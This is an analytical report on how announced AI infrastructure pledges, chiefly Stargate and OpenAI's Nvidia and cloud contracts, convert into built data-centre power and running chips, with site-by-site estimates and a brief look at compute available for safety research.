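# Do public AI investment pledges turn into computing power and safety research?

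## How an announced sum becomes working AI chips

Governments and companies regularly announce investments in artificial intelligence (AI) of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of this money is for data centres, large buildings where specialised chips train AI models and run them for users. The best-known example is Stargate, a $500 billion plan by the AI developer OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Such a figure is a pledge, meaning a sum of money or an amount of capacity that nobody is yet legally required to deliver. Turning a pledge into running chips takes years, during which projects can shrink, grow, fall behind schedule or change owners.

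Like investors, people who forecast AI progress, plan power grids or write AI law need to know how much of a pledge arrives. Computing capacity, or compute, is one of the main inputs to AI progress, and they often have little information about it except the announced figures. Researchers who test AI models for dangers, or look for ways to keep them under control, also need money and chips, and the size of a pledge doesn't show how much of either will reach them.

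### From press release to running chip

A pledge starts as a figure in a press release or speech, and at that point the announcement is the only evidence for it. The parties may then sign a letter of intent, which states that they plan a deal but is normally not binding. Phrases such as "up to" and "intends to" are signs that it isn't.

A signed lease or purchase order creates a commitment, which is an obligation to pay in future, though companies and journalists also use the word for mere pledges. Listed companies disclose large obligations in their securities filings, often in the notes. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the credit-rating agency Moody's had counted about $662 billion of data-centre leases that the largest American cloud companies had signed but that had not yet begun. A lease stays off the tenant's balance sheet until it begins.

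The project then needs funding, which can be traced through cash-flow statements, bond sales and loan agreements. Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. According to *AI data centers*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If that happens, the five together will have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace.

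The developer next needs permits and electricity. Many local authorities put permit applications online, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how much an outsider can learn from them. Air-quality permits are especially useful because the applications list the number and size of a data centre's emergency diesel generators. Developers often install enough generators to power the whole site at peak demand, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites. There is also a long queue for grid connections, and at least three of Stargate's seven American sites will burn gas on site to avoid it, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

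Satellite images show when the land is cleared, when the roofs go on and when the cooling equipment is installed. Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so Epoch AI counts the fans and chillers outside a building to estimate how much power the computers inside can use. It estimates that four in five of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years across its sites from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, though the shortest time is the owner's projection. A developer's "delivery date" can mislead, since it may mean only the day the tenant receives an empty building.

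Sales figures are the evidence for chip delivery. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and in November 2026 Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for a single quarter. It could not have booked that much revenue without shipping hardware. But delivered chips may not be in use yet, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that are ready for installation, whether or not anyone has switched them on.

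Operational capacity is the part of a site whose chips are installed, powered and running. Large sites open in phases, and announcements often don't make clear how much of a site is running. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At, a hostile but detailed commentary on the AI industry, points out that Amazon called its Project Rainier site in Indiana "fully operational" when seven of its thirty planned buildings were running.

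The last stage is deciding whether the chips will train new models, run experiments or answer customers' requests (inference). Outsiders see very little of this stage because permits and photographs don't reveal it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses reported figures to estimate that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, research and development took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

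### Dollars, megawatts and chips

Announcements measure capacity in three units that do not convert neatly into one another. Dollars are the most common unit and the least direct measure of computing capacity. Power can mean facility power, which is all the electricity a site can draw, including for cooling and lighting, or IT power, which is the smaller part that reaches the computers. When Epoch AI lacks better information, it assumes that facility power is 1.2 times IT power at sites of the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. It is seldom clear whether "one gigawatt" in a press release refers to facility power or IT power.

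AI chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that was the standard in 2023 and 2024. The total is the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divided by the H100's figure (about 1,979 trillion) and multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure uses peak speed and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which also affect performance, particularly for inference. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown almost twice as much as its 8-bit compute, which rose 2.6-fold.

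The conversion rate is the share of an announced sum or capacity that somebody has delivered by a stated date:

conversion rate = amount delivered by the date ÷ amount announced

The rate at which a pledge is fulfilled depends on the date and spending period used to calculate it, among other choices. Sites open building by building, so the rate can stay at zero for two years and then jump. If a company pledges $100 billion over four years and spends $20 billion in the first, it has spent 20% of the pledge, or 80% of an even yearly share. Comparing spending with even yearly shares can make a project that is exactly on schedule look badly late in its first year, because land and foundations come early and cost relatively little, while the computer hardware, about two thirds of the cost, comes at the end.

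The share of a pledge that has been delivered also depends on the unit used to measure it. Stargate's sites in Abilene and Milam County, Texas, each have a planned facility power of 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects about 1.0 million H100-equivalents at Abilene and 2.5 million at Milam, because Milam will open later, with more efficient chips. If a company had pledged both sites and finished only Abilene, it would have delivered 50% of the power capacity and 29% of the compute.

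### A worked example: Milam County

SoftBank is to own the chips at Milam and OpenAI is to use them. As of 8 July 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects a capital cost of $32.5 billion, 857 megawatts of IT power and 2.496 million H100-equivalents, with the whole site running by the end of 2028. Land clearing began in September 2025, and by March 2026 steel was going up for the first building. No chips were running, so the conversion rate was zero for both power and compute. The page lists the current cost as $0.0 billion because Epoch AI counts capital only when capacity starts to work, so that figure leaves out money already spent on construction.

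Dividing the cost by the power gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $27 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Dividing it by the number of chips gives about $13,000 per H100-equivalent. These ratios mostly reflect assumptions, not findings about Milam. Epoch AI's model uses the same $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power for every site: $26 billion for servers and networks, and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. The 857 megawatts of IT power is the owner's stated 1.2 gigawatts divided by the default factor of 1.4. The chip count is a projection for a site whose hardware the page lists as unknown. In effect, the cost, IT power and chip count all depend on one disclosed number, the 1.2 gigawatts.

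The cost figure covers computer hardware, electrical and cooling equipment, the building, construction labour and land, but not running costs. It probably also leaves out power plants, since Epoch AI's related model of a typical one-gigawatt site assumes that all electricity comes from the grid. At Milam, however, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy plans to build generation and storage for most of the supply. In Epoch AI's model, owning and running a gigawatt of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year when the capital cost is spread over the equipment's life, or about $13 billion if the servers last only three years.

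A common rule of thumb says $50 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia has gone higher. At its Taipei keynote in 2026 the company put the cost at $50–60 billion, soon to reach $80–100 billion, according to a transcript, CEOInterviews' *William Dally on AI infrastructure investment*. The research firm Bernstein had arrived at about $35 billion in autumn 2025, in an analysis that the Investing.com article *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* summarises. Foxconn, which assembles servers, gave up to $47 billion for sites with Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, as reported in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Applied to Milam, the estimates give very different totals, depending also on which gigawatt they refer to:

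| Estimate | $ billion per gigawatt | Milam, if this means IT power | Milam, if this means facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, 2025 | 35 | $30 billion | $42 billion |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 38 (IT power) | $32.5 billion | does not apply |
| Foxconn, 2026 | 47 | $40 billion | $56 billion |
| Rule of thumb | 50 | $43 billion | $60 billion |

The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. Epoch AI's 2025 figure of $44 billion was per gigawatt of server power, while today's $38 billion is per gigawatt of IT power, which Epoch AI takes to be 1.14 times server power. Dividing 44 by 1.14 gives 38.6, so the estimate has hardly changed. The rest of the gap is more real. Nvidia's figure calls for some caution because the company sells the most expensive part of the building, but Foxconn's number also reflects the price of new hardware, while Epoch AI assumes that cost per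 watt stays the same from one chip generation to the next. Milam will open with Vera Rubin or something later, so $32.5 billion is more likely too low than too high.

### When a true dollar figure misleads

An accurate sum can still give a wrong idea of how much compute it stands for, because several companies can count the same chip. If SoftBank buys a chip from Nvidia, installs it at Milam and makes it available to OpenAI for a fee, the chip's cost can correctly appear in SoftBank's investment total, Nvidia's revenue and OpenAI's spending plans. Renting compute is normal in this industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American cloud companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI and its rival Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Adding the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 to the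 capex of the companies it rents from would count much of the same hardware twice.

Totals also include spending on facilities that do no computing. Amazon's capital expenditure covers warehouses as well as data centres. Even Stargate, an AI project, includes a site in Lordstown, Ohio, that is mainly a factory for servers and data-centre equipment.

Another mistake is to compare the total value of a long contract, which is the figure headlines give, with a single year's capex. The $662 billion of future leases is such a total. If those leases ran for fifteen years on average (a length chosen only for illustration), the companies would pay about $44 billion a year.

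Prices are the fourth trap, and they changed the fastest in 2026. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, which has become scarce. Morgan Stanley estimated that a Vera Rubin rack, a cabinet of 72 chips, would cost about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for its predecessor (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*). Memory's share of the cost rose from 9% to 26% (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*). Some of the extra money buys a faster machine, so the difference does not measure price increases alone.

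When memory prices rise, a company can spend all the money it pledged and still get fewer chips than it planned. Bernstein objected that Morgan Stanley had used outdated memory prices in its estimate for Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, and that the same rack could cost as much as $9.1 million, according to Wccftech's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. A billion dollars buys 128 racks at Morgan Stanley's price and 110 at Bernstein's, or 14% less compute. Foxconn's gigawatt holds 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, and they would cost $4.6 billion less at Morgan Stanley's price. By November, Nvidia was revising its own prices because of rising costs, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

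### The world's AI compute, and the part that serves safety

Chip sales give the most reliable count of how much AI computing power exists. Epoch AI estimates that the main chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes, a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to use. Stanford HAI gives a similar total of 17.1 million.

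Figures for 2026 are rougher. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported from Epoch AI's data that more than 60 large sites represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million, but some of the sites are still under construction, which may inflate the result. If the stock has grown at the 2.6-fold yearly rate that Li found for compute, it rose from 20 million in late 2025 to about 32 million by mid-2026 and will pass 50 million around the end of the year, with some 40 million of those running. The compute sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). With growth this fast, the longer a site takes to build, the smaller its share of the world's compute when it opens. Milam's 2.5 million H100-equivalents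 would have been an eighth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, but would be about a twentieth of the total at the end of 2026, two years before the site is due to be complete.

Only some of this compute serves safety. Safety capacity means the money, staff and compute used for evaluation and alignment research. In evaluation, developers or outsiders test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Some of this work happens inside the companies, where it competes with other research for the same chips, and some at government institutes, universities and non-profits, which mostly have few chips of their own. Epoch AI's estimate of how OpenAI splits its compute between inference and research and development does not include a separate figure for safety. OpenAI used about 1.7 million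 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and one percent of that would be about 17,000. At Milam's figure of $13,000 each, those would represent about $230 million of hardware and buildings.

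## Stargate in the United States

President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank beside him. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion "immediately". OpenAI was to operate the data centres, Oracle to provide and lease the servers, and SoftBank to handle the capital (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US*). The fourth partner was MGX, an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates. Within hours, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competed with OpenAI, wrote that the partners did not have the money.

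The developer Crusoe was already building one site, a data centre at Abilene, Texas, where land clearing had begun in May 2024, almost eight months before the ceremony. New sites took longer, and in August 2025 SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, admitted that the project was moving more slowly than the company had planned.

In September the partners named five more sites: Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio, and an unspecified Midwestern site, later identified as Port Washington, Wisconsin. In their press release, as Construction Dive summarised it, they reported nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment, and described Stargate as "ahead of schedule" to reach $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025. That deadline can only have applied to choosing sites and announcing deals, since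 only a single building at Abilene was running that week. Jackson gives the end of 2028 as the date for finished capacity. A seventh site, in Saline Township, Michigan, followed in October and took the plans past 8 gigawatts and $450 billion, Reuters reported.

Since January, the partners had begun to use "Stargate" for a wider range of deals that gave OpenAI computing capacity, as Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* points out. The 7 gigawatts included capacity from an $11.9 billion contract with the cloud company CoreWeave, signed in March 2025. Part of the growth in the planned total therefore came from relabelling other deals as Stargate.

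### Abilene, and the correction of April 2026

The most detailed independent count comes from Epoch AI, which combines satellite images, permits and company statements. For Abilene, it had six sources on electrical capacity, including the substations, the chillers around the buildings and the gas turbines. Estimates from these ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147, which corresponds to 103 megawatts of IT power. Crusoe had also disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. With eight buildings, the site comes to 824 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.2 gigawatts of facility power.

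The opening dates were harder to establish. In a review of all seven sites published on 17 April 2026, Epoch AI put Abilene's operational capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, equivalent to four buildings. Five days later Oracle posted that "200MW is already operational" there. Two buildings have 206 megawatts of IT power, so the post implied that only two were running. On 23 April Epoch AI halved its figure to 0.3 gigawatts.

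The correction did not change the estimate of power per building. The April figure was double the correct one because it counted two buildings that looked finished but were not yet running. Satellite images can show roofs and chillers, but the last months of work happen indoors, where technicians install and test racks. Epoch AI's usual error range covers how much power a site's equipment can support, not when its buildings start running. Timing errors are most likely while a site is opening, and they shrink as a share of the total as more buildings open. The two misjudged buildings were half of the April count but would be a quarter of the finished site.

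Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) now has a building-by-building timeline, based on evidence that includes the number of cars parked outside. According to the timeline, the first building came online in September 2025 and the second in December, although Crusoe had declared the whole first phase "live" on 30 September. The timeline gives 23 May 2026 for buildings 3 and 4, which may be too early. Cleanview, a company that tracks American energy and data-centre projects, wrote in June that the two buildings were still not online, citing a Crusoe press release. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* adds that, according to their building permits, they should have been ready in March.

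Better evidence came on 10 September, when Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes that "delivered" means the chips are installed and ready, because Oracle owns the chips and not the buildings. It has only an estimate for the last two buildings. Building 8 looked in March about as Building 3 had looked the previous September. Epoch AI believed Building 3 had opened seven months later, in April, so it expected Building 8 to open by early November. But its timeline now has Building 3 opening in late May, after eight months. The same reasoning would put Building 8's opening in late November, or in December if Cleanview is right. It is safest to say that Abilene has at least 618 megawatts running and is at or near 824.

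OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts, but dropped the plan in March 2026 and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 megawatts with Crusoe. This counts as a cancellation in tracking OpenAI's pledge, but it changes little in forecasts of the total supply of compute, because Microsoft replaced OpenAI as the customer.

### Power plants on site

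To avoid waiting for a grid connection, Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 360-megawatt gas plant at Abilene five months before the White House event, and received it within six days. It bought turbines derived from aircraft engines because the larger turbines that utilities use had waiting times of up to seven years. Crusoe announced the opening of the first two buildings twelve months after vertical construction began, a shorter time than for any other project Cleanview has measured.

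The approach has had drawbacks. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that problems with power and cooling equipment caused outages of several days during the first winter. Crusoe's chief executive has said its data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips, which is roughly double the usual price of an empty building with power. Epoch AI's model includes $12 billion for everything except the computer hardware, so its estimate of $31.2 billion for Abilene is probably several billion too low. Amazon instead used grid power at its Indiana site for Anthropic, which passed one gigawatt in March 2026.

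Until recently, the power plant was the clearest obstacle at Shackelford County. The campus needs about 2 gigawatts, and the gas supplier VoltaGrid had a permit for 709 megawatts, enough for three or four of the ten planned buildings. On 19 November 2026, Texas granted a new permit for 620 gas engines totalling 2,582 megawatts, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026). The timing helped OpenAI. Texas had just ended a two-month pause in such approvals, and governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised to halt data-centre permits but says she cannot stop projects that already hold one. VoltaGrid still has to install and run the engines.

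The New Mexico site has no such clearance. According to Cleanview, it is planned to run on 2.45 gigawatts of off-grid fuel cells under an 18-year lease to Oracle. In March the state's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied natural gas, and environmental groups have asked the federal energy regulator for a slower review. Cleanview thinks this could delay the project by years.

### The other sites

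Epoch AI has found no running chips at Stargate sites other than Abilene. Of these, Shackelford County is furthest along. In an image from 4 September, Epoch AI could see roofs on five buildings and what looked like cooling equipment and generators being installed near three of them. The developer, Vantage, had promised to hand over the first building in late 2026. State filings list February 2027 as the end of construction, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) adds six months for fitting-out, which puts the first chips in August 2027 and the tenth building in November 2028.

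Four other sites share a projected completion date of 31 December 2028, which for most of them is an earlier date plus a year. At Milam, typical building times pointed to about January 2028, but Epoch AI allowed for delay. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) starts from a stormwater permit that runs to the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* (2026), the utility there is to supply full power from December 2027, with a possible one-year extension. Only Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* (2026) takes the date directly from a document, the site's environmental analysis. The extra year seems sensible after what happened at Abilene, but it is a judgement, and no observation points to December 2028 in particular.

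| Site | Planned IT power (MW) | Operational IT power (MW) | Planned compute (million H100-equivalents) | Estimated cost ($ billion) | Last reported state, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 824 | 618 confirmed, 824 estimated | 1.0 | 31.2 | Six of eight buildings delivered (September) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1,400 | 0 | 3.6 | 53.0 | Five of ten buildings roofed (September) |
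| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1,750 | 0 | 5.1 | 66.3 | Structural work, no finished roofs (June) |
| Milam County, Texas | 857 | 0 | 2.5 | 32.5 | Steel and roofing on first building (March) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 902 | 0 | 2.6 | 34.2 | Two buildings half roofed (July) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 988 | 0 | 2.9 | 37.4 | Groundwork for first building (March) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | up to 214 | 0 | under 0.3 | up to 8 | Some land cleared (February) |
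| Total | about 6,900 | 618 to 824 | about 18 | about 263 | |

The Lordstown figure is a rough conversion from Epoch AI's upper limit of 0.3 gigawatts of facility power. Several of the images are more than six months old, so the Michigan and Milam sites in particular are probably further along than the table shows.

It is also unclear who owns the hardware. Epoch AI lists SoftBank as the owner of the chips at Milam, but according to the data-centre directory Baxtel, OpenAI is supplying its own servers in two buildings that it leases for 15 years. Whichever company owns the hardware has to find about $20 billion to pay for it.

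### Three conversion rates

Stargate's 10-gigawatt target could refer to facility power or IT power, and the conversion rate depends a good deal on which it is. The facility-power figures below use Epoch AI's ratio of roughly 1.4 watts of facility power to 1 watt of IT power.

| Capacity counted | Share of target, if 10 GW is IT power | Share of target, if 10 GW is facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Running, confirmed by Oracle | 6% | 9% |
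| Running, Epoch AI's estimate | 8% | 12% |
| Under construction, without Abilene and Lordstown | 59% | 83% |

Only the figure for running capacity is strictly a conversion rate, because unfinished data centers can't be used to train models. The last row overstates the project's progress because it counts a whole site once work has begun. At Shackelford County, for example, three of the ten buildings were still only cleared ground in September.

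The third rate compares the cost of the sites with the $500 billion pledge. Epoch AI estimates that the seven sites would cost about $263 billion when finished, or 53% of the pledge. The part that may already be running cost $31.2 billion, or 6%. The gap between 53% and the full pledge mostly reflects a disagreement about prices rather than missing capacity. The pledge of $500 billion for 10 gigawatts works out at $50 billion per gigawatt, the industry's rule of thumb, while Epoch AI's model uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If the rule of thumb refers to facility power, the same seven sites would cost about $485 billion. The power figures are therefore the better guide to what Stargate is building.

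The target has also changed. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a further 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The campus is separate from Epoch AI's seven sites and as large as the original target. The lease runs for 20 years, and Nvidia is backing the finance for the first half (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*). Local terms are not yet final. On 18 November Pike County (2026) published a draft for public comment, before any definitive agreement with SB Energy. The draft foresees up to seventeen buildings, with annual payments due only for those that SB Energy builds. Adding this campus to Stargate's target would halve the share in operation, with no change in operating capacity.

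### Was it empty, and is it on schedule?

Musk's charge that there was no money has not held up well. Epoch AI ranked Abilene third among the world's known AI data centres by IT power and second by compute in late November 2026. Investors had put together $11.6 billion for its second phase by May 2025, and the long leases at Milam and in New Mexico show the partners moving from pledges towards commitments.

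A weaker form of the charge has better support. The only operating site was under construction before the announcement, so the conversion rate for sites begun after January 2025 is zero. The promise of $100 billion "immediately" also appears unmet. The capacity in operation was worth $7.8 billion at the end of 2025 and is still worth less than a third of the promised sum. The partners have spent more than that if unfinished buildings are counted, but how much more is not public.

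Stargate has missed several near-term deadlines, but its four-year deadline is still ahead. SoftBank conceded a delay within seven months, and Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene opened at least two months late. Epoch AI concluded in April that there was enough time to finish by 2029.

Abilene's record gives a rough check on that. If all eight buildings were running by 1 November, the site took 29 months to go from land clearing to 824 megawatts, or about 28 megawatts a month. At the same average pace, Milam, Port Washington and Saline Township would finish before the end of 2028. Shackelford County would reach about 83% of its planned capacity by then, and New Mexico about 63%. Together, the six large sites would have 5.8 of their 6.7 gigawatts of IT power. The larger sites could go faster by working on more buildings at once. But construction could also be slower than at Abilene, which had its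 first gas permit before the rush for turbines, and New Mexico has a blocked pipeline. A shortfall of a tenth to a quarter at the end of 2028 seems more likely than full delivery or collapse.

OpenAI's recent behaviour suggests it cannot comfortably wait that long. A newer $20 billion project on the Georgia coast ran into trouble with the utility in August (Skibell, 2026, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*). By September the company was looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to meet immediate demand (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*). One building at Abilene draws about five times as much.

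## OpenAI's contracts with chip and cloud suppliers

OpenAI rents nearly all its compute, so it spends very little on its own buildings and equipment. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that the company had no debt and only $46 million of capital expenditure in a quarter, or less than $200 million a year at that rate. How many of OpenAI's pledges turn into working chips therefore depends on its contracts with landlords, cloud companies and chip makers.

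### Nvidia's $100 billion letter

On 22 September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI in stages as each gigawatt is deployed, or up to $10 billion per gigawatt if the stages are equal. The companies planned to have the first gigawatt running on Vera Rubin systems in the second half of 2026 and to settle the details of the agreement "in the coming weeks".

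The wording of the letter of intent did not oblige Nvidia to pay. Lichtenberg (2025) described the letter accurately, but the headline, *Nvidia pours $100 billion into OpenAI*, gave the impression that Nvidia was already paying. Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the news.

The plan was circular because Nvidia would pay OpenAI $10 billion for shares, and OpenAI would put the money towards a data centre whose largest expense would be Nvidia's own systems. At the rule-of-thumb price of $50 billion per gigawatt, servers and networks would cost about $34 billion if they made up the same share of the total as in Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's $10 billion would cover less than a third of that, and OpenAI and its partners would have to find the other $40 billion for the gigawatt.

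Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it can make $10 billion worth of products for roughly $2.5 billion. If OpenAI could not have bought those products without Nvidia's money, Nvidia would in effect have acquired $10 billion of OpenAI shares for $2.5 billion, whereas it would have paid full price for the shares if OpenAI would have bought the products anyway. Much of the argument about circular deals is about which of these is closer to the truth.

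Nvidia and OpenAI took much longer than a few weeks to settle the details of the $100 billion deal they announced in September. On 2 December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that "we still haven't completed a definitive agreement" (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*). Analysts had estimated that the deal could bring Nvidia up to $500 billion in revenue. Nvidia's own forecast for Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems in 2025 and 2026 was also about $500 billion, but Kress said it included nothing from the new deal, so the delay gave no reason to correct it, unlike the September headline. OpenAI was still getting its Nvidia chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

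At the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI had stalled after some people inside Nvidia expressed doubts. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, called the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense". But he also told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would invest "one step at a time" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*). The pledge was not legally binding. When asked whether the first gigawatt was on schedule, Huang said it was "up to OpenAI".

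### The $30 billion that replaced it

Nvidia instead bought a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). BriefTea's *OpenAI projects $278 billion in spending by 2030* reports that the purchase was part of a $122 billion funding round that OpenAI completed in March. At the $852 billion valuation given in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, the stake is about 3.5% of the company.

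The round closed, but Nvidia does not seem to have paid the whole $30 billion at once. In its filing for the quarter to 26 April, Nvidia reported investments of $18.6 billion in all private companies and infrastructure funds together, so it cannot have paid OpenAI the full sum in that quarter. Nvidia's next filing put its net additions to private shareholdings between January and 26 July at $31.0 billion. If OpenAI had received all its money by then, only about $1 billion would have been left for all the other private companies in which Nvidia invests. Nvidia also had $25 billion of equity investments still to make, "subject to certain contingencies", with $18 billion of that due by January 2027. Nvidia was most likely still paying for its OpenAI shares in the summer. The September pledge's conversion rate is therefore 30% in agreed money and probably somewhat lower in cash.

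The first gigawatt is almost certainly late too, as OpenAI is very unlikely to have that much Vera Rubin capacity running by 31 December. Nvidia announced in November that Vera Rubin had shipped, and Shilov put the system's revenue at $20 billion. At Morgan Stanley's price of $7.8 million per rack, that is about 2,600 racks for all of Nvidia's customers, while Foxconn's gigawatt holds 3,557. The racks also take months to install.

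### $1.4 trillion, $600 billion and the yearly bill

In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Not all of these were binding contracts. The 10-gigawatt deal with Nvidia, for example, was only a letter of intent. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a much smaller figure for its compute spending, about $600 billion by 2030.

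The February total is 57% lower than Altman's, but it covers fewer years. Altman's total averages $175 billion a year over eight years. If "by 2030" means the five years from 2026 to 2030, the February total averages $120 billion a year, or 31% less.

Even 31% may overstate the cut, because OpenAI's spending starts low and rises. If it spends the planned $50 billion in 2026 and then increases spending by the same percentage every year, it would need annual growth of 34% to reach $1.4 trillion in eight years. It would then have spent about $490 billion by the end of 2030. The February plan has it spending $600 billion by then, which needs annual growth of 45% and would be an increase rather than a cut. OpenAI has not published a year-by-year spending plan, and the two totals may not cover quite the same costs, so this calculation shows only that the figures are compatible with no cut.

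In July, Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that OpenAI was raising the total again, from $600 billion to $750 billion. An investor presentation from the same month gave a total of $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. In the table, we assume that the $856 billion also covers spending to 2030.

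| Total for compute | Period | Average per year | Yearly growth needed from $50 billion in 2026 | Spending in 2030 at that growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion (November 2025) | 8 years | $175 billion | 34% | $163 billion |
| $600 billion (February 2026) | 5 years | $120 billion | 45% | $221 billion |
| $750 billion (July 2026) | 5 years | $150 billion | 57% | $304 billion |
| $856 billion (July 2026) | 5 years | $171 billion | 64% | $366 billion |

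The $366 billion in the last row is slightly more than the $350 billion in total revenue that OpenAI projects for 2030, according to BriefTea. The higher totals therefore require either years of outside funding or spending that rises early and then levels off.

So far OpenAI's yearly spending has been a small fraction of these averages. The company spent $34 billion in total in 2025, against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Compute was only part of that spending. OpenAI's cash burn, the amount by which its cash spending exceeded cash income, was $8 billion. Adding that to revenue gives about $21 billion of cash spending, so the compute OpenAI paid for in cash probably cost less than $21 billion. The rest of the $34 billion would be costs that used no cash in 2025, such as pay in shares.

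OpenAI is spending more in 2026 than it planned. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company is on track to burn $45 billion this year and $40 billion next year. In February it forecast $25 billion for this year, according to 智东西's *曝OpenAI开支超预期80%！投资人已“感到厌倦”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the reporting. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion, about 16% more than it forecast earlier in the year. Adding revenue to cash burn, as for 2025, gives a rough estimate of $80 billion in cash spending, compared with about $55 billion under the earlier forecasts. It is unclear how much of the extra went on compute, because OpenAI is also paying for a custom chip and a consumer device.

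OpenAI's ability to raise money now limits its plans. It first sought $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early December it had raised $11 billion and extended the deadline for investors. At next year's expected rate of cash burn, the full $20 billion would last six months.

### The Ohio guarantee

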